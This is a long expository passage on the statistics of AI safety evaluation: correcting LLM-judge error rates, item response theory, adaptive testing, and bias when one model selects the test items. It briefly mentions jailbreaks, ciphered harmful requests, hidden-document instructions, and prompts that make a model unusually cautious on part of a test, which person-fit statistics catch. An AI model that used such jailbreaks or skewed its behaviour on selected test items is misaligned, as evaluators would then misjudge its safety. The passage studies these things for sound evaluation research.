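AdversaBench doesn't show that confirmation is unnecessary. Its target was so weak that most prompts broke it on the first attempt, so the judges saw few safe responses and had few chances to raise a false alarm. In the example of 10,000 responses, 99.5% are safe, so the judge has thousands of chances. The high agreement between AdversaBench's judges is also weak evidence that they were right. Khandelwal measured agreement only on the response that ended each search, where about 95% of the votes were for failure. Two judges who flagged nearly everything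 without reading it would also agree nearly all the time. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts agreement for chance, was slightly below zero for every pair of judges.

Khandelwal also tried 15 of the confirmed prompts on a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and reports from a preliminary manual review that a substantial fraction worked there too. He gives no success rate. The larger model belongs to the same family as the target and had served as both the main attacker and one of the judges, so the result is weak evidence that the prompts would work on unrelated models.

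### Judge errors and policy disputes

In one of the seven cases where AdversaBench's judges split, the prompt asked for both a summary in exactly three sentences and a detailed explanation. The target model wrote several paragraphs. Two judges failed the response for breaking the limit, and the third passed it. Khandelwal had decided in advance that the limit took priority, so the response failed under his rule, but the third judge hadn't necessarily misread anything.

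Safety policies produce many cases like this. Suppose a user asks how burglars open a common type of lock, and the model explains. One reviewer might mark the response unsafe because it gives instructions for a crime, while another marks it safe because the same information is on any locksmith's website. Both understand the response but disagree about what the policy allows. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) identifies items with no stable best answer as one of three recurring sources of bad labels, and argues that they make poor test items even where they are usable for training. Adversarial selection probably increases the share of such items, since Phang and colleagues found that people agree less often about adversarially filtered examples.

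A blind second review helps separate the two kinds of case. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reviewers who saw only the request and the response rechecked 84 responses on which an automated judge and the first human label had disagreed. They agreed with the judge on 18, so about a fifth of its apparent errors were human mistakes or close calls. But rechecking only the disagreements can't make a judge look worse, because it never uncovers cases where the judge and the first reviewer made the same mistake.

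Plain errors are simple to score. The evaluator corrects the verdict and checks every other model's response to that item, since the same mistake probably affected those too. If the item itself is faulty and can't be fixed, the evaluator drops it for all models.

A disputed case should go first to whoever wrote the policy. If they can't settle it, the evaluator should report it separately and give a range. Suppose a model clearly fails 20 of 60 items and reviewers can't agree about another 10. Its failure rate is 33% if all the disputed responses count as safe and 50% if they all count as unsafe. A majority vote would produce a single number in between and hide the dispute. Scale AI's requirement that three specialists agree also hides it, because every split decision counts in the model's favour.

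### Correcting the rate for judge error

An evaluator who knows how often the judge errs can correct the overall failure rate without knowing which verdicts were wrong. The standard method comes from a 1978 paper on medical screening by Rogan and Gladen. The judge's sensitivity, s, is the share of real failures that it flags. Its specificity is the share of safe responses that it passes, and its false-alarm rate, f, is one minus the specificity. If the true failure rate is θ, then

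observed rate = s·θ + f·(1 − θ)

and so, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes it for failure rates,

θ = (observed rate − f) / (s − f)

In the example, the judge flags 1.495% of responses, s is 1 and f is 1%, so the formula gives the true rate of 0.5%.

This works well when failures are common. When they are rare, the calculation subtracts two nearly equal numbers, and a small error in f can be larger than the answer. Suppose the evaluator hand-checks 500 safe responses to estimate f, and the judge wrongly flagged 5 of them. The true f could plausibly be from 0.4% to 2.3%. At 0.4% the corrected failure rate is 1.1%, and at anything above 1.5% it is negative. Estimating f to within 0.1 percentage points would take about 38,000 hand-checked safe responses, nearly four times as many responses as the evaluator set out to measure. Actual calibration sets are often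 tiny. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) corrects a judge's verdicts on 65,704 comparisons using a specificity estimated from 94 cases, three of which the judge got wrong.

A judge with low sensitivity creates the opposite problem by missing real failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that detected only about a fifth of the known failure patterns in AI agents handling transactions. If such a judge finds no failures, there may still be many, and independent human checks are the only way to find out.

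The formula also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the items being scored as on the items used to estimate those rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) makes this point about reusing one calibration for several models. Selected sets violate the assumption badly. If the judge repeats its verdicts on the 150 flagged items, the observed failure rate is 100%, and correcting it with f at 1% leaves it at 100%, although only a third of the items are real failures. The false-alarm rate on these items is actually 100%, because the set's only safe responses are ones the judge wrongly flagged.

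With numbers this small, it is easier for people to read all 150 flagged responses. They will make mistakes too, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) applies the same formula to human labels. People also need to read a random sample of the 9,850 responses that the judge passed. If they read 300 and find nothing unsafe, the judge could still have missed about 100 failures, twice as many as it caught.

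## Can models that were given different items be placed on one scale?

Suppose one company reports that its model, A, passed 80% of a set of safety prompts, and another reports that its model, B, passed 50% of a different set. Model A may be safer, or B's prompts may have been harder. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* that security testing often has this problem. Evaluators adjust their attacks to each model, so differences in average attack success rates reflect the attacks as well as the models.

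Exam boards face the same problem when students take different versions of an exam. One established solution is item response theory (IRT), a statistical model that estimates test-takers' abilities and items' difficulties together on one scale.

### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

The two-parameter version of IRT gives the chance that a model passes an item as

P(pass) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a probability and turns zero into 50%.

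In a safety test, a model's ability, θ (theta), is its tendency to respond safely, whether or not that takes skill. An item's difficulty, b, is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of passing. Its discrimination, a, sets how steeply the chance of passing rises around that point. If a model's ability is one unit above an item's difficulty, it passes 73% of the time when a = 1 and 95% of the time when a = 3. When a = 0.2, it passes 55% of the time, so the item barely separates this model from a weaker one.

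Suppose that all the prompts in the example have a = 1, and that Model A's prompts have a difficulty of 0 and Model B's have a difficulty of 2. Model B passed half of its prompts, so its ability θ equals their difficulty, 2. Model A passed 80%, so its ability is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. Model B is therefore safer despite its lower pass rate. If the companies swapped prompts, B should pass about 88% of A's set and A about 35% of B's. They could test this prediction by running a few dozen of each other's prompts.

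To estimate ability from items of mixed difficulty, the evaluator looks for the θ at which

Σ a·x = Σ a·P(θ)

where x is 1 for each pass and 0 for each failure, and both sums run over the items that the model answered. The model's responses enter only on the left-hand side, so when two models answer the same items, the one with the larger Σ a·x gets the higher ability. If every item has the same discrimination, that is just the number of passes, and IRT ranks the models exactly as their pass rates do. Passing a hard item earns no more credit than passing an easy one. Difficulty matters when the models answer different items.

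### Where the difficulties come from

The difficulties were known in the example, but in practice an evaluator has to estimate them from a table of results with a row for each model and a column for each item. In a step called calibration, a program searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make those results most probable. The evaluator can then hold the item values fixed and estimate a new model's ability from whichever items it answers.

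The scale's zero and unit are both arbitrary. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves θ − b unchanged for every pair, so the predictions stay the same. They also stay the same if all the abilities and difficulties are doubled and the discriminations are halved. Researchers often fix the zero and the unit by giving the calibration models an average ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A model with an ability of 2 is then two standard deviations safer than the average calibration model, but it could still be dangerous, because all the calibration models might be.

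The same freedom causes trouble when different models have answered different items. If one group of models answered only set A and another answered only set B, the program could add 5 to the second group's abilities and to set B's difficulties without fitting the data any worse. To place both groups on one scale, the evaluator has to either assume that they are equally safe on average or link the sets, for example through models that answered items from both.

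The links can be fairly sparse. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models and 38 capability benchmarks on one scale, using whole-benchmark scores instead of single items. It had only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations. To keep enough overlap, the researchers dropped any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

The difficulty of adversarially selected items is hard to estimate. If every model tested fails an item, the item must be hard for them, but we can't tell from the data how hard. In Humanity's Last Exam, for instance, the models used for screening got all the selected exact-answer questions wrong, so their responses could not have shown which of those questions were harder. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, note that items that every model fails are all assigned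 effectively the same maximum difficulty, so a fixed calibration can't distinguish between them when a stronger model arrives. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest and hardest benchmarks for a related reason, which is that few models have done well on them yet.

### How an adaptive test chooses its items

Once the items have known difficulties, the evaluator can use adaptive testing to match them to each model's ability. Veldkamp and Verschoor (2019), in *Robust Computerized Adaptive Testing*, describe the usual procedure, which for a language model goes like this:

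1. Start with a provisional ability, usually the average, θ = 0.
2. Calculate how much information each unused item would provide at that ability, and pick the item that provides the most.
3. Run the model on the item and judge the response.
4. Re-estimate the ability from all the responses so far.
5. Return to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of items or when the estimate is precise enough.

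"Information" has an exact meaning here. The Fisher information of an item at ability θ is

I(θ) = a²P(1 − P)

and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information from all the items. P(1 − P) is largest when P is 50%, which happens when the item's difficulty equals the model's ability. Discrimination enters as a square, so at its best point an item with a = 2 is worth four items with a = 1.

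Suppose every item has a = 1.5, and the evaluator assumes before testing that abilities follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model passes an item of difficulty 0, and its estimated ability rises to 0.49. It passes an item of difficulty 0.5, and the estimate rises to 0.87. It then fails an item of difficulty 0.9, and the estimate drops to 0.58. The standard error has fallen from 1 to about 0.6, and after twenty well-matched items it would be about 0.3.

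The next table shows how much information items of different difficulty give about a model whose true ability is 1, again with a = 1.5. The last column gives the number of such items needed to reduce the standard error to 0.3 without prior assumptions.

| Item difficulty (b) | Chance of passing | Information | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 98.9% | 0.024 | 455 |
| 0 | 81.8% | 0.336 | 34 |
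| 1 | 50.0% | 0.563 | 20 |
| 2 | 18.2% | 0.336 | 34 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 0.102 | 110 |
| 4 | 1.1% | 0.024 | 455 |

An item at b = 1 carries about 23 times as much information as one at b = 4. The model fails the harder item almost every time, so the evaluator learns little from another failure. The evaluator learns just as little from an item at b = −2, because the model nearly always passes it.

Someone searching for failures would want the item at b = 4, but an adaptive test would almost never choose it. *Application*, an online textbook chapter from the Stanford AIMS Lab, applies the adaptive rule to attacks on language models. The evaluator tries a stronger attack if the model resists a moderate one, or a weaker attack if it fails, to find the level at which the model begins to fail.

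With a well-stocked item pool, an adaptive test pushes every model towards failing about half of its items, however safe the model is. The raw failure rate is therefore nearly useless, and the evaluator has to report the model's estimated ability instead.

Hofmann and colleagues tested the procedure, which they call Fluid Benchmarking, on six capability benchmarks. They calibrated the items on 102 models, then tested saved copies of six other models from different stages of training. To check the results, they used performance on one benchmark to predict a model's rank on another that measures the same skill. With ten randomly chosen items and plain accuracy, the predictions were off by 20.0 places on average. Scoring random items with IRT reduced the error to 14.1 places, and choosing the items adaptively reduced it to 10.1. With 500 items, the advantage over plain accuracy shrank to less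 than one place.

Fluid Benchmarking also avoided most faulty items. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge, a random selection of 100 questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, compared with 0.01 in an adaptive selection. A question with a wrong answer key usually has low discrimination, because strong models are no more likely than weak ones to give the "right" answer, so the adaptive rule does not select it. This protection depends on what kind of mistake the judge makes. If a judge mistakes every polite refusal for compliance, the item may separate models very sharply by how polite they are rather than how safe they are.

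### What eight safety benchmarks measure

Two studies from 2026 apply these methods to safety tests. The larger, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), is a collaboration between independent researchers and the UK AI Security Institute. The team ran up to 192 models on eight public benchmarks with 5,255 items in all. Some items are harmful requests, some are harmless requests that look harmful, and others test whether a model tells the truth. The team collected one response per item, with the models' randomness set to zero, and scored it with the benchmark's own judge.

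They fitted a separate two-parameter model to each benchmark, which gave every model eight ability scores. They then applied factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying traits behind many correlated measurements, to the 134 models with complete results. One trait explained 47% of the variation in the scores, two explained 69% and three 77%. They named the three traits refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

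Refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01. Among the benchmarks for refusal strictness, scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two sets of harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. Both were negatively correlated (−0.67 to −0.77) with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, where the right response is to answer harmless requests that look harmful. So models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

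When the three scores are averaged, gains and losses partly cancel out. If harmful requests dominate the average, a developer could also raise it by making the model refuse more requests of every kind. Stanford AIMS Lab warns of the same mistake and recommends including harmless items in any test of resistance to attack.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried reversing the OR-Bench-Hard score, so that refusing harmless requests counted as a point, before averaging all eight benchmarks. With 25 random items, this raised the correlation between the short test's ranking of models and the full ranking from 0.65 to 0.82, a bigger gain than any of their item-selection methods produced. The reversed average is more consistent because it comes closer to measuring how readily a model refuses, which isn't the same as how safe it is.

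The contextual harm trait is less certain. It rests on two benchmarks, AdvBench and Health-ORSC. These were also the only two that the team scored by searching responses for set phrases, so the scoring method may account for part of what they share. The team considers the finding of at least two traits robust but leaves the exact number open.

The study also measured how far the tests could be shortened. The team calibrated the items on three quarters of the models and tested the short versions on the rest, repeating this with 20 random splits. About ten adaptively chosen items were enough to estimate scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18–34% less error than ten random items. These short tests used only 1–3% of the items, and their model rankings correlated at 0.92 to 0.94 with those from the full tests. But by 50 items, random selection estimated the score at least as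 well as adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks. Adaptive testing is therefore most useful when an evaluator can use very few items, for example because experts must read each response.

### Models that tie near the ceiling

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva et al., 2026) fitted the two-parameter model to six safety benchmarks, with between 29 and 82 models on each. It focused particularly on benchmarks that nearly every model passes. On a set of 1,000 prompts called Anthropic Red Team, 67 of 77 models gave safe responses more than 95% of the time. The estimated abilities of these 67 ranged from 1.19 to 6.06, so IRT spread out models that had similar rates of safe responses.

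Much of that spread comes from the scale itself. A model with a safety score of 0.957 fails 43 of the 1,000 prompts, and one with 0.999 fails a single prompt, so the difference is already large in raw failure counts. The logistic curve stretches the top of the range, so moving from 43 failures to one requires a large rise in ability. Across the six benchmarks, the ranking by ability correlated with the ranking by plain safety score at between 0.97 and 1.00, which is unsurprising when every model has answered the same items.

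The estimates are also least precise at the top of the scale, where few prompts are hard enough to be informative. If every item had a = 1, the standard error of the ability estimate would be about 0.16 for the model with 43 failures and about 1 for the model with one failure. A single extra failure could move the second model a long way down the scale. However evaluators score the easy prompts, they still need harder ones to separate the safest models.

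The savings from adaptive testing varied widely between benchmarks. Spagliardi and colleagues calibrated the items on most of the models and then ranked ten others, repeating this with 70 to 100 random splits. The table shows the correlation between the short tests' rankings and the full rankings.

| Benchmark | Full length | Short test | Adaptive items | Random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
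| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 38 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

Six well-chosen items out of 5,694 ranked the models on AIR-Bench almost as well as 38 did. On HarmBench, random items were as good as adaptive ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found an advantage for ten adaptive items on HarmBench, but they had far more models to calibrate with and mainly measured how well the short test recovered the score.

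SafetyBench is the clearest failure, since adaptive selection did worse than random selection even with thousands of items. Only 29 models had been tested on the benchmark, and holding out ten left 19 to calibrate 11,435 items. The small number of models is probably part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because a biology benchmark with the same number of models and only 1,273 items showed a modest gain.

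### The best items look worse in a second sample

An adaptive test picks items with high estimated discrimination, and some of those estimates are high by luck. This is regression to the mean again, this time for items instead of models. Testing specialists call it capitalisation on chance.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured this effect. They split their models at random into two halves and calibrated the items separately on each. They then selected the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and checked their discrimination in the other. The items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. An item's maximum information is proportional to the square of its discrimination, so an item that keeps 28% of its discrimination provides only about 8% of its estimated maximum information.

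In the extreme case, an item separates the models perfectly, so that every model above a certain ability passes and every model below it fails. A steeper curve then always fits better, so the estimated discrimination grows without limit. This is rare with thousands of test-takers, but it will happen often with a hundred models and thousands of items.

To prevent this, the team added priors, which are mild assumptions that extreme item values are unlikely. The top items then kept 68% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench. This is a large improvement, but an item that keeps 68% of its discrimination still provides less than half the predicted information. All the team's other results use these corrected fits.

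The same thing happens in human testing, even with much larger samples. Veldkamp and Verschoor describe a simulation with 100 items that were identical except for small errors in their estimated values. A program that picked the ten items that looked best overstated the information in the test by 20%. Olea, Barrada and colleagues (2012), in *Computerized Adaptive Testing*, simulated tests calibrated on 500 to 2,000 people and found that the reported precision could be 40% too high. The problem was worse when the sample was smaller or the pool was larger relative to the length of the test. Safety benchmarks have both disadvantages, because they are calibrated on fewer than 200 models and a test might use ten items from a pool of hundreds or thousands.

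van der Linden and Glas, in *Cross-validating item parameter estimation in adaptive testing*, recommend cross-validation, which means checking results on data that played no part in the selection. One version is to calibrate the pool twice on separate samples, choose items with one set of values and estimate ability with the other. This is the same remedy as selecting failures on one run and scoring them on another, except that here the evaluator has to divide up the models, and there may not be enough of them.

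A simpler remedy is to ignore discrimination when choosing each item and pick the one whose difficulty is closest to the current ability estimate. Olea and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which this method gave almost unbiased estimates of a test's precision. But the test then uses more items with ordinary discrimination, so its ability estimates are noisier.

Researchers disagree about whether to estimate a separate discrimination for each item, as the two-parameter model does, or to give every item the same value, as the simpler Rasch model does. Truong and colleagues, with 172 models and 22 datasets, found that the two-parameter model predicted responses no better than the Rasch model, and thought the small number of models was the likely reason. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues rejected equal discrimination on all eight of their benchmarks with a standard statistical test, but the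 Rasch model did better on seven of the eight under a criterion that penalises extra parameters more heavily. These results are compatible, because items almost certainly differ in discrimination, but fewer than 200 models may be too few to show reliably which items discriminate well.

### Where safety tests break the assumptions

IRT can compare models tested on different items only if its assumptions roughly hold. The two-parameter IRT model assumes that one trait explains the responses to every item on a scale. The factor analysis shows that this assumption fails for a pool of several safety benchmarks, and it can also fail within a single benchmark. Spagliardi and colleagues note that a model might resist direct harmful requests and still be easy to manipulate through instructions hidden in a document.

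If items measure different traits, an adaptive test might give one model mostly direct requests and another mostly hidden instructions, then report both results as the same ability. The usual solution is a separate scale for each trait. Truong and colleagues did find that one ability estimate per model predicted responses nearly as well as a separate estimate for each dataset (0.83 versus 0.87, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). But much of that accuracy came from knowing how hard each question was, so it is weak evidence that the models differ along a single trait.

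The statistical model also assumes that higher ability always means a better chance of passing. But an attacker might write a harmful request in a cipher. A weak model can't read it and gives a harmless reply, a stronger model decodes it and complies, and a still stronger and better-trained model decodes it and refuses. If ability on the rest of the test rises with general skill, the chance of passing this item falls and then rises again, so a curve that only rises can't describe it.

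**Independent items.** IRT assumes that, for a model of given ability, knowing the result on one item doesn't help predict the result on another. Automated searches violate this assumption badly because they tend to produce many rewordings of one successful attack. If ten rewordings always succeed or fail together, an evaluator who counts them as ten items instead of one will report a standard error about a third of its proper size. *CalibratedRubric* (2026), a study of scoring open-ended answers, recommends using Yen's Q₃ to find pairs of items whose results are still correlated after accounting for the model's ability. The paper lists this dependence as a limitation of its own experiments because the check had not been completed. A simple precaution is to keep only one attack from each family.

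An evaluator who calibrates items on today's models and uses them to score next year's assumes that the items' difficulties will stay the same. But if a developer trains a new model to refuse one well-known jailbreak, that item becomes easy for the new model even if the model's general robustness hasn't changed. An item's difficulty can also depend on which model helped select it, and the two-parameter model has no term for this interaction between model and item. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that their item values describe the models they tested and are not fixed properties of the prompts.

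Some of the best evidence on stability comes from translated tests. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave about 100 models the same questions in up to 11 languages and calibrated each language separately. They then measured how well the languages agreed on the order of the items, where 1 means the same order in every language and values near 0 mean unrelated orders. On a set of school mathematics problems, agreement was 0.53 for difficulty but only 0.19 for discrimination. Noise doesn't seem to explain the gap, because estimates from separate halves of the models agreed strongly within each language. Translating a test differs from giving it to a new generation of models, and these were capability questions, but the result is another reason to trust an item's estimated difficulty more than its discrimination.

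Dhar and colleagues also found that the instability was concentrated in particular items. An item shows differential item functioning when it is harder for one group than for another, even after allowing for the groups' overall abilities. The team used the most stable items as anchors to line up the scales, then looked for items whose difficulty still shifted. A safety evaluator could do the same with old and new models, but would need to keep some items in use for years and recalibrate the others as new results come in. Keeping items in use is difficult if developers may train on them.

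The fitted model can also help audit a single result. Person-fit statistics flag a model whose pattern of passes and failures is improbable for its estimated ability. In the study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, these statistics flagged at least 80% of the runs in which a prompt had told the model to be unusually cautious on only part of the test.

Low discrimination can also be ambiguous. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) cautions that an item with a weak link to the total score may be measuring something different, and need not be faulty. In safety testing, that item could be the important one. Adaptive testing is much better suited to ranking models than to finding faults. For example, a prompt that gets weapon instructions from one otherwise safe model and from no other does little to rank the models, so an adaptive test will probably never use it, and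 the evaluator will never see the failure.

Even when all the assumptions hold, a short test has the same weaknesses as the full benchmark. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say their results show only that fewer items can reproduce the full benchmark. Those results don't show that the benchmark predicts how safely a model will behave in deployment, or that the same items will still be informative about future models.

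## Is a comparison fair when one of the models helped to pick the items?

Models A and B answer the same 1,000 prompts, and each fails 50, so by this measure they are equally safe. Both models fail 25 of the same prompts, and each fails 25 that the other passes. We assume for now that both models give the same result every time they see a prompt.

If models A and B each fail 50 items, and 25 of those items are the same, a test set built from A's failures makes B look twice as safe, because A fails all 50 items and B fails 25. A set built from B's failures does the reverse. A set built from both models' failures has 75 items, and each model fails 50 of them, or 67%.

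Rerunning A would remove any regression to the mean, but there is none here because A fails the same 50 prompts every time. The set is overfitted to A, the model used to select it, because it consists of prompts that A fails, and B fails only half of them.

The size of the error depends on how many failures A and B share. If they shared 45, B would fail 90% of A's set, which is close to a fair result. If their failures were unrelated, they would share only two or three by chance, so B would fail about 5% of A's set and look twenty times as safe as A.

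### A term for the pairing of model and item

The two-parameter IRT model can't describe this, because it gives each item one difficulty for all models. The usual fix is to add an interaction term, γ (gamma), for each pairing of a model with an item:

P(pass) = σ(a(θ − b) + γ)

A positive γ means that the model does better on the item than its ability and the item's difficulty predict. For example, its developer may have trained it to refuse that jailbreak. A negative γ means that the model has a weakness that other models of the same ability don't have. The γ values average zero for each model and for each item, because any nonzero average would be counted as part of the model's ability or the item's difficulty.

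When an evaluator keeps the items that A failed, A failed some because they are difficult for every model, some by chance, and some because its γ is low. The items in the last group will count against A on every later run.

Suppose every item has a = 1 and a difficulty two units below the models' ability, and each model's γ is +2 on half the items and −2 on the rest. Each model then fails 2% of the time on items where its γ is +2 and 50% of the time where it is −2, or 26% overall, so the models are equally safe. The evaluator runs A once on every item, keeps the items it fails, and runs all the models again on those. A fails 48% of the time. B, whose γ values are unrelated to A's, still fails 26%. A third model, which has the same γ as A on three quarters of the items, fails 37%.

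The third model stands for a close relative of the selector, such as a later version or a model built on the same base. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models that had both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly had picked the same wrong option. On a leaderboard with 349 models, the average was 42%, against 13% for random choices. Sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture added about 8.

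Accuracy mattered too. On a second leaderboard, with 71 models, when two models both failed an item, they made the same mistake about 13 points more often if each was one standard deviation more accurate than average, but only 2 points more often if they shared a developer. These figures are only indirect evidence about how often two models fail the same item. Khandelwal reports that many prompts found against one Llama model also worked on a larger one, which is consistent with related models failing on the same items, but he tried no unrelated model for comparison.

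Estimating γ for each pairing takes repeated attempts, because a single surprising failure could be bad luck. Checking whether a comparison is fair requires only each model's score on each selector's items.

### Filtering the same tests with 18 different models

In 2021, Phang and colleagues ran what is still the broadest experiment on this question. They used each of 18 language models in turn to filter four existing tests, then scored all 18 on every filtered version. Two of the tests, MNLI and SNLI, ask how one sentence relates to another. The other two, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, are multiple-choice tests of common sense. The models were the leading ones of the time, including BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, and had between 45 million and 1.5 billion parameters.

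Phang and colleagues used a modified version of AFLite, the filtering algorithm described earlier. The original filters a whole dataset before the split into training and test items. Phang and colleagues wanted to alter only the test items, so they fitted the simple classifiers only to the training examples. In each round they deleted every test item whose answer those classifiers predicted reliably, however many there were. In most cases, the first round removed more than half the test items.

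Filtering with stronger models produced harder test sets. Most models scored 80–90% on the full MNLI test, but none scored above 45% on the items left after filtering with the strongest DeBERTa model, where guessing would give 33%. Scores on the commonsense tests fell less, and most models stayed well above chance.

The models' ranking depended on which model selected the items. On MNLI and SNLI, strong selectors changed the ranking greatly. On the commonsense tests, better models still tended to rank higher, but the exact order varied. A model that was also the selector usually dropped several places from its rank on the unfiltered test. None gained places, and the only ones that didn't drop were the weakest, which were already last.

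Phang and colleagues used one copy of each model to filter the items and tested another. They trained the two copies separately for the task, starting from the same pretrained model, and averaged the results over several runs. The penalty therefore comes from something the copies have in common, and bad luck in a single run can't explain it.

Phang and colleagues offer another explanation for the scrambled rankings, which is that a strong enough filter leaves every model close to guessing on the remaining items. Scores on the filtered MNLI set all lay between about 35% and 45%, so a few lucky answers could move a model several places. This noise probably explains much of the general disorder, but it does not explain the penalty on selectors well. It would push selectors in the middle of the ranking up about as often as down, and those selectors fell too.

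The filtering also favoured questions that people disagree about. Five crowdworkers had labelled each MNLI and SNLI test item, and the stronger the selector, the less the crowdworkers agreed on the items it kept. Some of those items may be hard, and others ambiguous or mislabelled. Small differences between models on such a set may depend on which reading of an ambiguous sentence became the official answer.

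### When BERT and RoBERTa change places

People who write new items against a live model can target its weaknesses more directly than filtering an existing pool does. Phang and colleagues ran a smaller check on two sets written this way, Adversarial NLI and AdversarialQA. In the second and third rounds of Adversarial NLI, most models scored at about chance, but RoBERTa, which was used to select the items in those rounds, scored clearly below chance. Only two of the models they tested had been used to select items for these sets, so they drew no firm conclusion.

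The papers that introduced the two sets contain a more direct comparison. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) had people write sentence pairs against BERT in the first round and against RoBERTa in the next two. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) collected a separate set of reading questions against each model. The table shows the share of correct answers from versions of BERT and RoBERTa trained on the same ordinary data.

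| Items | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, ordinary (MNLI) | 86.7% | 90.8% |
| Sentence pairs against BERT, round 1 | 0.0% | 47.6% |
| Sentence pairs against RoBERTa, round 2 | 28.9% | 25.4% |
| Sentence pairs against RoBERTa, round 3 | 28.8% | 22.1% |
| Reading questions, ordinary (SQuAD) | 74.8% | 73.2% |
| Reading questions against BERT | 24.4% | 31.3% |
| Reading questions against RoBERTa | 17.3% | 16.1% |

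RoBERTa does better than BERT on ordinary sentence pairs and far better on the pairs written against BERT. BERT automatically scores zero on those, because the organisers kept only pairs that this same model got wrong. BERT does better on the pairs written against RoBERTa. Its lead in round 2 could be chance, but its lead in round 3, which has 1,200 items, is too large for that. The RoBERTa in the table had less training than the versions the writers worked against, but it still did worse than guessing. Nie and colleagues concluded that the writers had found weaknesses in the model class, not just in one model.

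The reading questions show the same reversal on a smaller scale. *Beat the AI* also measured how much of the drop in score was specific to the copy of the model that the questions were written against. When the researchers retrained RoBERTa with different random starting values, it correctly answered 16% of the questions that the original had got entirely wrong. BERT, a different model, correctly answered 17%. Most of those questions were therefore hard for both models, and RoBERTa's disadvantage from being the target was small. BERT's disadvantage on the questions written against it was larger, since RoBERTa beat it there by 7 points. The reversal remained after the researchers trained both models on all the adversarial sets together.

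### A test from 2026

These models are tiny by current standards. The nearest recent equivalent is *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026), which measures how often a model can pick the right option without seeing the question. It uses an exam for Ukrainian judges with 11,990 four-option questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 38%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so some of the options gave the answer away.

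Ovcharov showed Haiku each item eight times with the options in random order, and removed the items it got right five or more times. On the 8,128 that remained, Haiku scored 20%, worse than guessing. GPT-5.6, which had no part in the selection, scored 52%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 32%. In November, Ovcharov added more models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 49%.

Some models tend to answer "A" or "D" whatever the options say, so Ovcharov subtracted the score that each model would get from such habits alone. GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still had 24 to 27 points left. Fourteen of the eighteen models that took no part in the selection, most of them weaker, had no more than about 3. A set that one model fails can thus be much easier for a stronger one, and we can't tell this from the score of the model that helped to select the items.

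In a comparison of twelve models, Ovcharov found that models that chose the same option as Haiku more often tended to have a larger drop in score from the removed items to the remaining ones. The correlation was 0.89, but it falls to 0.58 without Llama 3.1 8B, which answered "A" 92% of the time, almost regardless of what the options said. Sharing a developer with Haiku was a poor guide to similarity, since Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 matched Haiku's choices less often than nine models from other companies did.

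Haiku's handicap seems to be limited to the behaviour that Ovcharov selected on. When the models could see the questions, Haiku scored 23 points lower on the remaining items than on the removed ones. The gap was 25 points for Llama 3.3 70B and 27 for Gemma 3 12B, so Haiku's was no larger than those of models that played no part in the filtering. But because the study used only one selector, we can't tell whether a different one would have changed the ranking.

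Using one developer's models to select test items is still accepted practice. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) built *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, a Google DeepMind reasoning test, by repeatedly making each of 23 tasks harder until two Gemini models both scored below 70%. Sometimes they studied how a model was solving a task and changed the task to block that method. In one case, longer logical expressions hadn't made the task harder for the model because it treated them as Python code. A change that blocks one model's method doesn't lower the score of a rival that never used it.

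All these results concern capability. Failures to refuse might overlap less between developers, because each company trains its models to its own policy, or they might overlap more, because people tend to try popular jailbreaks on every model. Nobody appears to have run an experiment like Phang and colleagues' on harmful requests with current models.

### The case for keeping a model in the loop

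The fullest defence of these sets is *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), which describes a platform where people write items against current models. It argues that when a system does critical work, its worst-case performance is much more interesting than its average performance. An ordinary test set soon stops revealing faults, while people working against a live model keep finding them. Other people check each item, so the set doesn't simply fill up with trick questions that have wrong answers.

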